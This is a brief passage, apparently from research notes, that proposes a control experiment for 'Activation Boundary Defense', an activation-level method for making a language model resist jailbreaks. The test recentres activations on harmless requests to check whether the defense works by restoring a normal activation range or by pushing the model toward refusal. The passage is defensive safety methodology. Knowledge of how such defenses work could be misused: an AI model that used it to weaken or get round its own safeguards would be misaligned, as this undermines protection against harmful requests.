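A simple control for Activation Boundary Defense would compute $\mu$ from harmless requests and leave the layers and other settings unchanged. If each coordinate has its own $\mu$ and the method works by restoring a normal range, the new centre should protect the model about as well. If the method works by pulling activations towards those of refused requests, the protection should shrink or disappear. Tuning the settings again for the new centre would spoil the comparison, because the search rewards refusal and could produce it in another way.
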